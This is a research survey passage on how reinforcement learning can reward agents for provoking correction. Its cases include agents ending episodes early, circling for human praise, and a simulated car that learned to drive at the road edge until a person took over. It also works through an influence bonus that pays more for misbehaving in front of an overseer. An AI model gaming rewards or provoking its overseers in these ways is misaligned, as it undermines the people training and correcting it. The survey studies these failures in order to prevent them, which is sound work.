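Ending the episode looks attractive because most algorithms add nothing to the return afterwards, which amounts to a reward of zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this distorts a kind of imitation learning in which a network is trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and its output serves as the reward. Early in training, the agent is clumsy and easy to distinguish from the expert, so in one common version of the method most rewards are negative. The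 agents often learned to finish early instead of imitating the expert. In a version where rewards can only be positive, agents may move in loops to keep collecting them.

The same thing happens in simpler settings. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a simulated pendulum has to stay upright, and the episode ends if it tips too far. When every step is penalised, letting the pendulum fall becomes a false optimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, where the algorithm can get stuck. Penalising the ending or rewarding every step survived reduces the problem. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for the effect with two tasks in which the agent can end the episode or carry on. Every step earns −1 in one task and +1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards ending does well on the first and badly on the second.

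Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always picks the action with the highest expected return. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes any action that is certain to end its existence at once. If rewards are never negative, it avoids such actions, provided that some alternative has a value above zero. Subtracting 1 from every reward is enough to turn one agent into the other. Developers often regard such a shift as harmless, and it is when every episode lasts equally long, because all courses of action then lose the same amount. Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently, since no computer could run the universal agents in their theory.

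Some developers use the effect on purpose. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains language models to give up on problems they can't solve, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a valid refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of success is p, trying has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so giving up has the higher expected reward whenever p is below one half. Here the model stops itself, but the incentive is the same as when an overseer stops it.

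Ending an episode discourages the behaviour that triggered it when the agent would otherwise have earned more reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) includes a game in which the agent earns rewards for overtaking other cars, while an imaginary passenger dislikes it when the car collects coins. The game never tells the agent this. As the coins add up, the passenger becomes more likely to end the ride, which stops all rewards. Agents with a suitable algorithm learned to leave the coins alone because ending the ride would lose them further rewards.

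### Bonuses for surprise and influence

In many tasks an agent seldom earns any reward at first, so developers add a bonus for exploring. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces one such bonus to Schmidhuber, who proposed in 1991 that an agent should earn a reward proportional to its error in predicting what happens next. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) does this with neural networks. One network predicts a summary of the next observation, and the size of its error is the bonus. Another network learns to infer which action the agent took, and this training shapes the summary to hold only information relevant to the agent's actions. The summary would tend to omit leaves moving in the wind, but it would keep an overseer's shout when the agent does something wrong, because the shout reveals what the agent did.

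The bonus for a shout should fade as the agent learns to predict the shout. If the overseer shouts, laughs or does nothing at random, the bonus would persist. According to *Curiosity-Critic*, an agent can never learn to predict random events, so the bonus for them doesn't decay, and Schmidhuber's original version does no better than acting at random. In the same year as that version, he proposed rewarding the improvement in prediction instead of the error. The bonus then runs out whether or not the overseer is predictable.

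A bonus for influence applies more directly to an overseer. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pay an agent for changing what other agents do:

reward = α × (reward from the environment) + β × (influence)

The influence term compares two sets of probabilities for the other agent's next action. One set is conditional on what the first agent actually did, and the other is an average over everything it might have done. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart:

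influence = Σ p(reaction | action) × ln[p(reaction | action) / p(reaction)]

Suppose an agent misbehaves 10% of the time, and an overseer intervenes after 90% of the misbehaviour and 1% of everything else. Overall, the overseer intervenes 9.9% of the time. Misbehaving then has an influence of about 1.77, and behaving well has an influence of about 0.07. The agent therefore earns a bonus about 25 times as large for misbehaving as for behaving well, whether the overseer's intervention is friendly or angry.

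This effect is limited because the average changes as the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent misbehaves half of the time, the bonus is about 0.44 for misbehaving and 0.55 for behaving well. An agent that learned from the bonus alone would settle at misbehaving a little under half of the time, where the two bonuses are equal. A large enough reward for the actual task, or a small enough β, removes the problem.

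Jaques and colleagues saw no behaviour this perverse in their experiments, where agents gathered apples in two games that require cooperation. The groups with the influence bonus collected more apples. In one game, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements where to look. But none of the agents was an overseer, and Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent might influence others in a non-cooperative way.

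According to the paper, the danger disappears when agents influence each other only through messages, because the listener can ignore unhelpful ones. But an overseer whose job is to stop a robot from breaking things has to react when it picks up a vase, even if reacting helps them with little else.

### Does the model have to want the correction?

An agent need not make these calculations itself, or see that an error brings help, for training to strengthen its errors. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that this computation need not refer to reward at all. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may simply become better at recognising rubbish and carrying it.

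The essay calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. It disputes the common argument that training must produce such agents because it selects for high reward, since evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as clean floors in a cleaning task.

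This reply doesn't cover every case. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The idealised agent of Martin and colleagues compares future returns before it acts, so reward is its target by definition. A later note in the essay also concedes that language models differ from the robot, because they have been trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Training could strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has.

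None of the five routes depends on who is right, because a positive advantage strengthens an error regardless of the model's goal. If a repair chatbot learned to leave out the valve through one of these routes, its written reasoning might not show the cause.

The distinction affects what happens later. A model that leaves out the valve only out of habit might go on doing so when nobody is there to notice, whereas a model that aimed at being corrected would have no reason to err where nobody could correct it. The habit is arguably worse for the person with the leaking tap.

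On the essay's account, an error must also occur during training before the algorithm can strengthen it by any of the five routes. An agent that never happens to drive towards the edge of the road can't learn that doing so brings help. *Knowing When to Quit* used rewards that favoured refusals, but the models refused so rarely that waiting for examples would have taken far too long, so the training added a refusal alongside each failed attempt. Training is therefore more likely to strengthen an error that a model already makes occasionally than an elaborate scheme to provoke the overseer.

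### When the routes are closed

To prevent most of the ways training could strengthen a behaviour it corrects, developers can end the episode after a single answer and score, attach a large enough penalty to each correction, or give an action no credit for anything that happens after the correction.

| Route | Single answer and score | Correction costs more than it brings | Credit stops at the correction |
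|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Least bad answer | Open | Open if every answer in the group draws a correction | Open |
| Activity count | Closed if later messages don't count | Closed | Open if the correction itself counts |
| Escape from penalties | Closed | Closed | Open if the remaining steps would have cost more |
| Surprise or influence | Closed if the bonus ignores later reactions | Closed | Open if the reaction itself earns the bonus |

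Subtracting the same penalty from the reward of every answer in a group has no effect in GRPO, because the group's mean reward falls by the same amount. Preventing a failed answer from getting a positive advantage in GRPO requires a fixed standard, such as the one in *CoRPO*.

Stopping credit at the correction prevents the later success from rewarding the error, but it can also strengthen the error, because later penalties no longer count against it. In the 20-step example, the agent would again swap −1.4 for a value near zero. Kostrikov and colleagues addressed the equivalent problem in imitation learning by making the algorithm learn a value for the state after an episode ends, instead of leaving that value at zero.

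Mathematics problems with an automatic checker nearly rule out all five routes. The model gives one answer, nobody steps in to help, and the reward includes no activity count or exploration bonus. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained three language models in this setting by penalising wrong answers and leaving right ones unrewarded. (Their "negative reinforcement" is what a behaviour analyst would call punishment.) The trained models did better than the originals whether they had one try at a problem or 256, and often matched or beat models trained with PPO or GRPO. The penalties lowered the probability of the wrong answers and spread it over other answers that the model was already reasonably likely to give. This helps if the right answer is among them, but otherwise the model may only exchange one mistake for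 another.

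## Do people's praise and scolding mislead an agent that maximises reward?

Some researchers train agents by having a person watch and press one key for praise and another for scolding, which a program turns into rewards. Experiments show that this feedback often misleads an agent that maximises reward, mostly through the praise. People tend to praise every step in the right direction, so the agent can earn more reward by going back and repeating those steps than by finishing the task. Scolding it for going back doesn't help if the praise that follows adds more reward than the scolding takes away.

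### The dog and the garden

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) uses a task in which an owner wants a dog, Fido, to walk up the path and into the house without trampling the flowerbeds. The task takes place on a three-by-three grid, with Fido starting at the bottom left and the house at the top right. The path goes up two tiles and then right two tiles, and the other four tiles are garden.

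Suppose the owner praises every correct step (+0.5), scolds every wrong one (−0.5) and gives Fido a biscuit for entering the house (+1). Fido is on the path, one step from the door. Instead of going in, he doubles back through the garden:

| Step | Where it takes him | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Garden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Down | Garden | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Left | Start of the path | +0.5 | −0.5 |
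| Up | Path | +0.5 | 0 |
| Up | Path | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right | Path, beside the door | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Fido is back where he was, one point better off, and he can still have the biscuit. This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns the learner to its starting state with a net gain:

F(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γⁿF(sₙ, aₙ, s₀) > 0

Here F is the teacher's feedback when the learner takes action a in one state and moves to the next. At a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, circling forever has a return of about 2.64, compared with 1 for the biscuit. At γ = 0.9, this loop is worth slightly less than the biscuit, but a shorter loop with only one step in the garden has a return of about 2.09. Fido prefers the biscuit to either loop only when γ is below about 0.83.

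The scolding still reduces Fido's total reward, but he goes into the garden because the owner praises him for coming out and for walking up the path again, much as an agent can learn to make errors that bring help. Ignoring discounting, each scolding would have to subtract more reward than two praises add for the six-step loop to lower his total. The owner could also stop praising the steps along the way and reward Fido only at the door.

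The repair chatbot could face similar incentives if users rated every message. A complete answer might earn one thumbs-up, for a total of +1. An answer that left out the valve might earn a thumbs-down, then a thumbs-up each for the apology, the missing step and a friendly question about whether the tap still drips, for a total of +2.

### Reinforcement or communication?

Fido circles because he treats feedback as reinforcement, something to collect. He could instead treat it as communication about what his owner wants. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, wrote a model of each kind of learner. The reward-maximising learner treats feedback as reward and chooses the action with the highest expected return:

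Q(s, a) = f₀ + max E[γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …]

where f₀ is the feedback on the action itself, f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback on later actions, and the maximum is over everything the learner might do next.

The action-signalling learner tries to work out the teacher's target policy, meaning the behaviour the teacher has in mind. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(target | history) ∝ P(target) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, target) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, target) × …

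The learner raises the probability of a target if that target would make the feedback so far likely. It then chooses the action most likely to be correct across all the targets it still considers possible.

Suppose Fido is beside the door and thinks his owner is equally likely to want him in the house or in the garden. He expects owners to give the right feedback nine times out of ten. One scolding for stepping into the garden raises the probability that his owner wants him in the house to 90%, and a second raises it to about 98.8%. Fido takes praise for leaving the garden as information about what to do when he is there, which doesn't make going in more attractive, so he has no reason to circle in and out.

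The two learners behave alike when the task is a single choice, such as which of several levers to press, so researchers need a task with several steps to find out which kind people have in mind when they teach.

### What people did

In 2015, Ho and colleagues gave the garden task to 39 people online. Each person watched 24 single steps, covering every possible move, and was told that each step came from a different dog. They responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Their feedback on the six-step loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39.

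About nine in ten of them also thought that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. So most people gave feedback that made the loop rewarding, even by their own estimate of what dogs like.

Seventeen people praised correct steps and scolded wrong ones, as the action-signalling model predicts. Another 17 rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, even a step away from the house. This feedback is even easier to exploit, because the dog can walk back and forth on the path without ever being scolded. Only one person gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising dog.

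The mixture of treats, shocks and words might have confused people about what the slider meant. Ho and colleagues checked this in 2019 with 80 new participants. Half could give only physical feedback, ranging from a shock to a biscuit, and the other half only verbal feedback, ranging from a harsh scolding to strong praise. In the physical group, 36 of the 40 people gave feedback containing at least one positive cycle, as did 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

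People might still remove the cycles once they got to know a particular dog. In the second experiment of 2015, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog was scripted to improve regardless of what they did, and on the last day it walked the six-step loop. The loop earned a total reward of +0.67 on average, and the total was positive in 24 of the 37 cases, fewer than before. People gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved.

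In a longer version of the experiment in the 2019 paper, 41 participants saw the dog do everything right for seven days before it walked the loop. By then the loop earned only +0.19, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Many people evidently phase out praise once a learner has mastered the task. But this may come too late for a reward-maximising dog, which has no reason to behave perfectly for seven days while circling still earns reward.

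### Teaching a learner that exploits the praise

The dogs in those experiments didn't learn, so people never had to deal with one that exploited their feedback. The third set of experiments in the 2019 paper used real learning algorithms. It had three versions with 180 people each, and every participant taught one of six algorithms for ten game days of up to ten steps each. Four algorithms maximised reward, two by trial and error and two by planning with a map of the grid. The other two were action-signalling learners. People could change their feedback at any time, so they could remove any cycle they noticed.

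Ho and colleagues first confirmed with simulated teachers that the task was feasible. A teacher that rewarded only entering the house, and moderately punished steps into the garden or back along the path, could teach all six algorithms.

The human teachers succeeded with the action-signalling learners. They also taught the reward-maximising learners to stay on the path, but often couldn't get them to go into the house. The planning algorithms, which were better at finding the behaviour that earned the most reward, were harder to teach than the trial-and-error ones. People didn't reduce their praise for the steps along the way any more when the learner was exploiting it than when it wasn't. In the first version, they gave the planners slightly more of this praise than they gave the trial-and-error learners.

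The results were similar when the dog made no random moves, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. The failure was therefore not specific to dogs or caused by random moves.

These results don't show that scolding worked as a reward. In the version without random moves, the reward-maximising dogs were about 27 times as likely to be on the path as off it during the last four days, so scolding them for entering the garden seems to have kept them out. But they stayed on the path instead of finishing. They may have been scolded for some of their steps backwards and kept taking them because praise for the next step forward made up for it. Scolding would then have failed to stop the behaviour, which is a weaker result than reinforcing it.

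It is less clear why people didn't adapt, but they may have misread what the learner was doing. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) showed recordings of learning agents to nine people in interviews and to 34 more in a questionnaire study. The observers tended to describe the agents in human terms, with goals, knowledge and decisions. In the interviews, for example, people inferred that an agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. An owner who thinks a circling dog is confused might well praise it for turning round. But Hilpert and colleagues didn't study what feedback people would give, so this explanation is still a guess.

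Real children and dogs learn from people who teach like this, though both are good at maximising rewards. Ho and colleagues think it likely that children and dogs understand the feedback as communication. Alternatively, other rewards may influence them. A dog may be tired or want its dinner, for example, and the experiments left such rewards out. The researchers also did not test whether parents create positive reward cycles that their children exploit.

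### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had already described the same problem under the name "positive circuits". They first noted that people are generous with reward. Of 46 people who trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and one gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the Tetris trainers were this generous to agents that couldn't clear even ten lines in a game.

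Because trainers give so much praise, an agent is likely to find a loop of actions with a net gain in reward. If it doesn't discount later rewards (γ = 1), repeating the loop forever has an infinite return, which no finite reward for reaching the goal can match. A slight discount may not be enough to fix this. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step has a return of 50, which is far more than a trainer can give for reaching the goal if the limit is a few points.

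Knox and Stone tested this on the hill task, in which the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. They fitted a model to each of 19 trainers' feedback and had a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the predicted feedback at different discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, because the car hadn't reached the top after 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The car did better at low values of γ, although it collected less predicted praise. However, the trainers had taught an agent that considered only immediate feedback, and they might have taught a more far-sighted one differently.

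A second experiment dealt with this by having 42 people train a simulated robot on a 30-cell grid, with the discount factor γ fixed beforehand. The robots again reached the goal less often as γ increased. Thirty-five of the trainers gave feedback that contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those who gave mostly negative reward.

One of these trainers, whose robot had γ = 0.9, complained that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Trainers of far-sighted robots generally gave a smaller share of positive reward. This and the finding that people don't adapt can both be true, because the share also falls if a robot makes more mistakes, while Ho and colleagues measured only the praise for correct steps.

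Part of the problem is that reaching the goal ends the praise, so the agent has an incentive to avoid the goal. This is the opposite of the incentive for an agent that misbehaves to escape penalties. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) changed the grid task so that a robot that reached the goal returned to the start and could keep earning praise. Robots with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 then did about equally well.

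The far-sighted robots had also learned more about the task's purpose. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training, nine of the 19 successful robots with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, and none of those with γ below 0.9 did. Making an agent short-sighted prevents it from circling for praise but also makes it more dependent on the exact route it was taught.

Keeping the task going was less effective with an algorithm that mostly updated its value estimates for cells near the robot. These robots typically took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for robots that updated every cell. Nearby cells had gained value from praise while distant ones were still at zero, so the robot tended to stay where it was. Agents in large environments usually have to learn this way because they can't keep recalculating the value of every possible situation.

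### TAMER

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids the loops by setting the discount factor to zero. It assumes that a trainer who judges an action has already considered the long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't need to add up later feedback. A TAMER agent learns in three steps:

1. It matches each key press to the actions just before it, allowing for the time people take to react. In the grid experiments, the window was 0.15 to 0.4 seconds before the press.
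2. It fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback on taking action a in state s.
3. It chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

A dog trained with TAMER and standing beside the door would compare +1 for the house with −0.5 for the garden, and go into the house. The praise for coming out of the garden would not count in favour of entering it. Other remedies, such as potential-based shaping and COACH, let the agent take later consequences into account.

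TAMER still depends on the trainer paying attention, because it learns only from the actions that people respond to. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) first tested whether people teach differently when they know that an agent is learning from them. In the experiment, 27 people were told that they were training a Tetris player and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. Both groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned about equally well. This may be because people mainly comment on what they see, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

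### An agent that played badly when ignored

Knox and colleagues then tried to get more feedback out of people by making the agent misbehave. They assigned trainers at random to three kinds of Tetris agent:

- 19 people trained an ordinary TAMER agent, which always chose the move with the highest predicted feedback.
- 30 people trained an agent that was more likely to choose bad moves when they had recently given little feedback.
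- 30 people trained an agent that misbehaved on a schedule copied from somebody else's session, so its bad moves didn't depend on their own attention.

The copied schedule was a good control. If bad play itself makes people press keys, both misbehaving agents should get more feedback than the ordinary one. If people also respond to the link between their silence and the bad play, the agent that reacts to its own trainer should get the most.

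In the full sample, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines a game, reasoning that deliberate bad moves are noticeable only if the agent normally plays well. This left 10 people with the reactive agent, 16 with the ordinary one and 10 with the copied schedule. In this smaller group, the reactive agent got more feedback than the ordinary one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

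Knox and colleagues describe this as the first causal evidence that misbehaviour can increase a teacher's attention. That seems too strong, because the type of agent affected who succeeded in training it, so the people left in the comparison were no longer a random selection. Those who trained a misbehaving agent successfully may have been unusually attentive to begin with.

The extra attention didn't help the misbehaving agents either. In the full sample, where the comparison was still randomised, the ordinary agents learned to play better than both kinds of misbehaving agent. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves taught the agents little about choosing between good ones, or that frustrated trainers gave worse feedback.

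Even a clear increase in feedback would not have meant that feedback was reinforcing the agent's bad moves, because the researchers had programmed the misbehaviour. Nor could TAMER have learned to misbehave to get more feedback, since it predicts only the feedback on the current move and gives no value to how often the trainer will press a key later. The trainer, however, may have found that the agent played better when they kept pressing keys, and so learned to give more feedback.

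## Have agents learned to provoke the person who corrects them?

The Tetris agents misbehaved because researchers had programmed them to. But Li and colleagues trained a simulated car that appears to have learned by itself to head for the edge of the road until a person took over. Most later work on takeovers guards against this behavior without showing that it occurs.

### The car that drove at the edge

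In the training method, HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), a person sits at a steering wheel and watches the agent drive in a simulator among other cars, traffic cones and warning triangles. When a situation is about to become dangerous, the person presses a paddle and takes over. The simulator then carries out the person's action instead of the agent's, and the program records both.

The agent receives no reward for getting anywhere and no penalty for crashing. The algorithm has to infer good driving from the takeovers. During a takeover, it raises the value of what the person did and lowers the value of what the agent would have done. The usual update then passes values back, with discounting, to earlier steps. The full method chooses actions to maximise

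Q(s, a) + H − Q_int(s, a)

where Q is the learned value, H is a bonus for varied actions, and Q_int is the expected total cost of future takeovers.

When Li and colleagues trained the car without the last term, it drove straight at the road boundary. In test scenes it had not seen in training, with nobody to take over, its success rate was 0.00, compared with 0.83 for the full method. They explain that the car had learned to make the person take over all the time, because takeovers increased the learned values.

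This explanation can hold even though the algorithm lowers the value of the action that the person overrides, because the person doesn't override the earlier steps that bring the car close to the edge. Those steps probably gained value because they led to places where the person had demonstrated good driving.

Li and colleagues ran this ablation once, with one person. The gap is far larger than the standard deviation across three runs of the full method (0.04), but a single run can't show how much results vary without the takeover cost.

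A success rate of zero would be weak evidence by itself, because two methods that only imitated the person scored 0.01 and 0.04 on the same benchmark, and imitation does not reward provoking a takeover. The car's direction is better evidence. It drove directly at the boundary, whereas a car that had never learned to steer away from the edge, because the person always did it, might drift off the road. Li and colleagues' explanation therefore seems more likely. However, the ablation results cover only the tests. A count of takeovers during training would help to settle the matter, because a car that was learning to provoke them should have needed more as training went on.

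### The price of a takeover

HACO charges the agent according to how much its action differs from the person's:

cost = 1 − (agent's action · person's action) / (length of agent's action × length of person's action)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for the pedals, and the agent steers right and accelerates (0.5, 0.5). If the person steers left and brakes (−0.5, −0.5), the actions are opposites and the cost is 2. If the person steers left but keeps accelerating (−0.5, 0.5), the cost is 1. If the agent was already doing what the person does, only more gently, the cost is zero.

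The agent is penalized only at the first step of each takeover. Q_int then carries that penalty back to the steps that led to the takeover, just as Q carries back the value of the person's driving. With both terms, the person drove for about 8,300 of the 30,000 training steps, and takeovers became less frequent as training went on.

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler design, a flat penalty of 1 for every takeover, and the car learned to stay where it started. They blame the person's reaction time. Suppose the car drifts towards a cone and then corrects itself, and the person takes over just as it is steering away. The flat penalty punishes the car for steering away, whereas the cosine penalty is close to zero because the person is steering the same way. A parked car also gives the person little reason to take over, and this car received no reward for moving, so it could avoid the penalty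 by parking without losing any reward. This result also comes from a single run.

The success rate fell to 0.397 when the person stepped in less often but drove for longer each time. People usually slow down to get a car out of trouble, and as a side effect, the agent trained with the full method drove slowly and often gave way at intersections.

### A second report

In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) used the same cosine cost and added another for disturbing the traffic behind the car. They report that the car drove straight at the boundary when they removed the takeover cost.

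| Training condition | Return, Li and colleagues | Success, Li and colleagues | Return, Huang and colleagues | Success, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 349.25 | 0.83 | 354.34 | 0.85 |
| No takeover cost | 84.77 | 0.00 | 82.0 | 0.02 |
| Flat takeover cost | 23.23 | 0.00 | 25.0 | 0.02 |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 220.03 | 0.397 | 219.0 | 0.397 |

The return here is a score for progress and speed, with a bonus for arriving. Huang and colleagues ran each of these ablations once, yet all three results are almost the same as HACO's. Different drivers take over at different moments, so one would expect more variation. Their figures for a comparison method called CPO also match HACO's exactly, apart from a traffic measure that HACO didn't have, which suggests they reused at least some earlier results. *HAIM-DRL* is therefore weak confirmation. Huang and colleagues also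 cite Wu and colleagues (2023) for the same behaviour.

### A flat penalty that worked

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) made the takeover the only source of reward. The step before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0, so a robot earns the highest possible return, zero, if no takeover occurs.

They argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, a safety driver might prevent a collision by slamming on the brakes. A car that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard, while a car that lost a point for the takeover would learn to avoid getting so close. On average, their robots did two to three times as well as robots trained with the best methods that imitate corrections.

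RLIF's penalty is as flat as the one that left HACO's car parked. The outcomes may differ because of when the supervisor steps in. HACO's driver reacted to danger, sometimes late. In many of RLIF's experiments, the supervisor was a program that usually stepped in as soon as the robot's action was worse than a reference action by a set margin. A robot that stood still would often fail that test, so it couldn't avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

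Even with this design, a robot might gain from a takeover. On a difficult stretch that would otherwise require three takeovers, it would lose one point instead of three if a single early takeover lasted the whole stretch. Luo and colleagues limit this by having the supervisor hand back control after a few steps. RLIF guards against provoked takeovers, but it can't show whether they would occur without the penalty, because the penalty is the robot's only reward signal.

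### When a program does the correcting

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) replaces the human supervisor with a program called a shield. The shield checks each action against a set of safety rules and a rough model of the environment, and replaces the action only if it could lead to a violation.

One of their shields controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. Up to two litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and once open it has to stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the agent tries to open it at 95 litres, the valve stays closed, and the training algorithm has to score an action that was never carried out.

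The algorithm can give the request a penalty, or it can give it whatever reward the safe action earned. Suppose a car near a wall has three options. Turning left earns +1, turning right earns −1, and the shield replaces driving straight at the wall with a left turn. If the car picks each option a third of the time, the two ways of scoring give different results:

| Option | Advantage if the wall gets the left turn's +1 | Advantage if the wall gets a penalty of −1 |
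|---|---|---|
| Turn left | +0.67 | +1.33 |
| Turn right | −1.33 | −0.67 |
| Drive at the wall | +0.67 | −0.67 |

With the borrowed reward, training at first makes the car more likely to choose the wall. As the car stops turning right, its average reward rises to +1, and the wall and the left turn become equally good. From then on, nothing discourages the car from choosing the wall. This is why Alshiekh and colleagues say that unsafe choices are likely to be part of an optimal policy. They consider this harmless as long as the shield stays on.

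The incentive is weaker than in HACO. A shielded car can turn left by itself, so if it chooses the wall and the shield turns it left instead, it does no better than its best safe option. The error may carry no penalty, but the car gains nothing by it. HACO's agent could gain from an error because the person could drive better than it could yet manage alone.

A penalty doesn't make it safe to switch the shield off either, because the final policy may still contain unsafe choices. Penalties may also make agents perform worse. In a grid with a moving obstacle, the only version that found the best route had no penalties, and its agent submitted a ranked list of three actions from which the shield took the first safe one. A version without penalties whose agent submitted one action at a time missed the best route, so penalties can't be the whole explanation. The experiments measured rewards, not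 how often agents proposed unsafe actions, so the argument about unsafe choices remains theoretical.

### Robots rewarded for finishing the task

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms. A person watches the arm and can take over with a three-dimensional mouse. The robot gets a reward only when a trained classifier labels the task complete. It gets no penalty for takeovers, and HACO's car failed when it was trained without one.

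HIL-SERL's robots nevertheless reached near-perfect success on almost all their tasks after one to two and a half hours of training. They assembled parts of a computer and knocked a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. One reason may be that a robot earns the same reward for finishing without help, whereas HACO's car had no reward to earn on its own. Discounting also makes the robot's reward worth more the sooner it finishes.

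Takeovers that carry no penalty may still slow learning. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide a rescued attempt into ordinary actions, the robot's bad actions and the person's recovery. HIL-SERL passes the final reward back through all three, so the bad actions get credit for a success that happened despite them. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that this reinforces similar mistakes.

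Their alternative, PACT, looks for the bad stretch with a model that estimates how much of the task is complete. If the estimate falls shortly before a takeover, the algorithm flags the steps from that point on. It then compares the values of the robot's action and the person's action at the takeover. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.6. The person evidently thought the robot's action was worse, so the algorithm subtracts up to 0.1 from the values in the flagged stretch, with the largest deductions near the end. If the person's action already has the higher value, the algorithm subtracts nothing, and the bad stretch may keep some credit for the rescue.

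On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT succeeded 82.5% of the time on average and HIL-SERL 58.0%. The person controlled the robot for 32.3% of training steps with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL. The gap in success was widest on an assembly task, where PACT succeeded in 62.5% of attempts and HIL-SERL in 10%. One would expect these results if HIL-SERL had been rewarding errors. But PACT also steers the robot directly towards the person's actions and away from its own rejected ones, which could have produced much of the improvement. More time under human control also doesn't mean that the robot provoked the takeovers, since a robot that learns slowly needs more help anyway.

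Researchers are still changing how training uses takeovers. *Res-HIL* (September 2026) uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward and treats the person's actions as examples to copy. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) assigns most of the correcting to two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other carries out a programmed plan, such as opening the gripper and trying the grasp again. A scheduler chooses between the helpers and the robot's own policy.

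The scheduler incurs a penalty for each call to a helper and for long periods of control. It must also periodically let the robot work unassisted, for longer stretches as the robot improves. People controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. But people and helpers together controlled it for 56.04%, so the system mainly replaced human help rather than reducing help overall.

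Lin and colleagues don't apply the penalty for help to the robot's own policy, which they train exactly as in HIL-SERL. An error that brings in a helper can therefore still get credit for the success that follows. In a ring-moving task, the robot's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% as it improved. That is hard to reconcile with a lasting habit of provoking help, though a weaker tendency early in training could have gone unnoticed.

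### Paying for takeovers

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) deliberately give the robot a bonus during takeovers. To learn when people step in, they first had eight people supervise simulated robots on three tasks. The supervisors tended to take over when a robot had stopped making progress, rather than after a single bad action.

The person's help was often poor, so the robot had less to gain from provoking it. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal. After a corrective action, the robot needed on average about 3.2 times as many steps as after the best available action, compared with 1.9 times as many after an action from the prepared demonstrations.

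Because of these flaws, Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't want the robot to copy people too closely. They use the bonus to encourage it to try the kinds of actions people had tried. But they warn that an ordinary critic, the network that estimates values, would pass the bonus back to earlier steps and reinforce the actions that caused the takeover. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95, the step before a takeover would gain 0.475.

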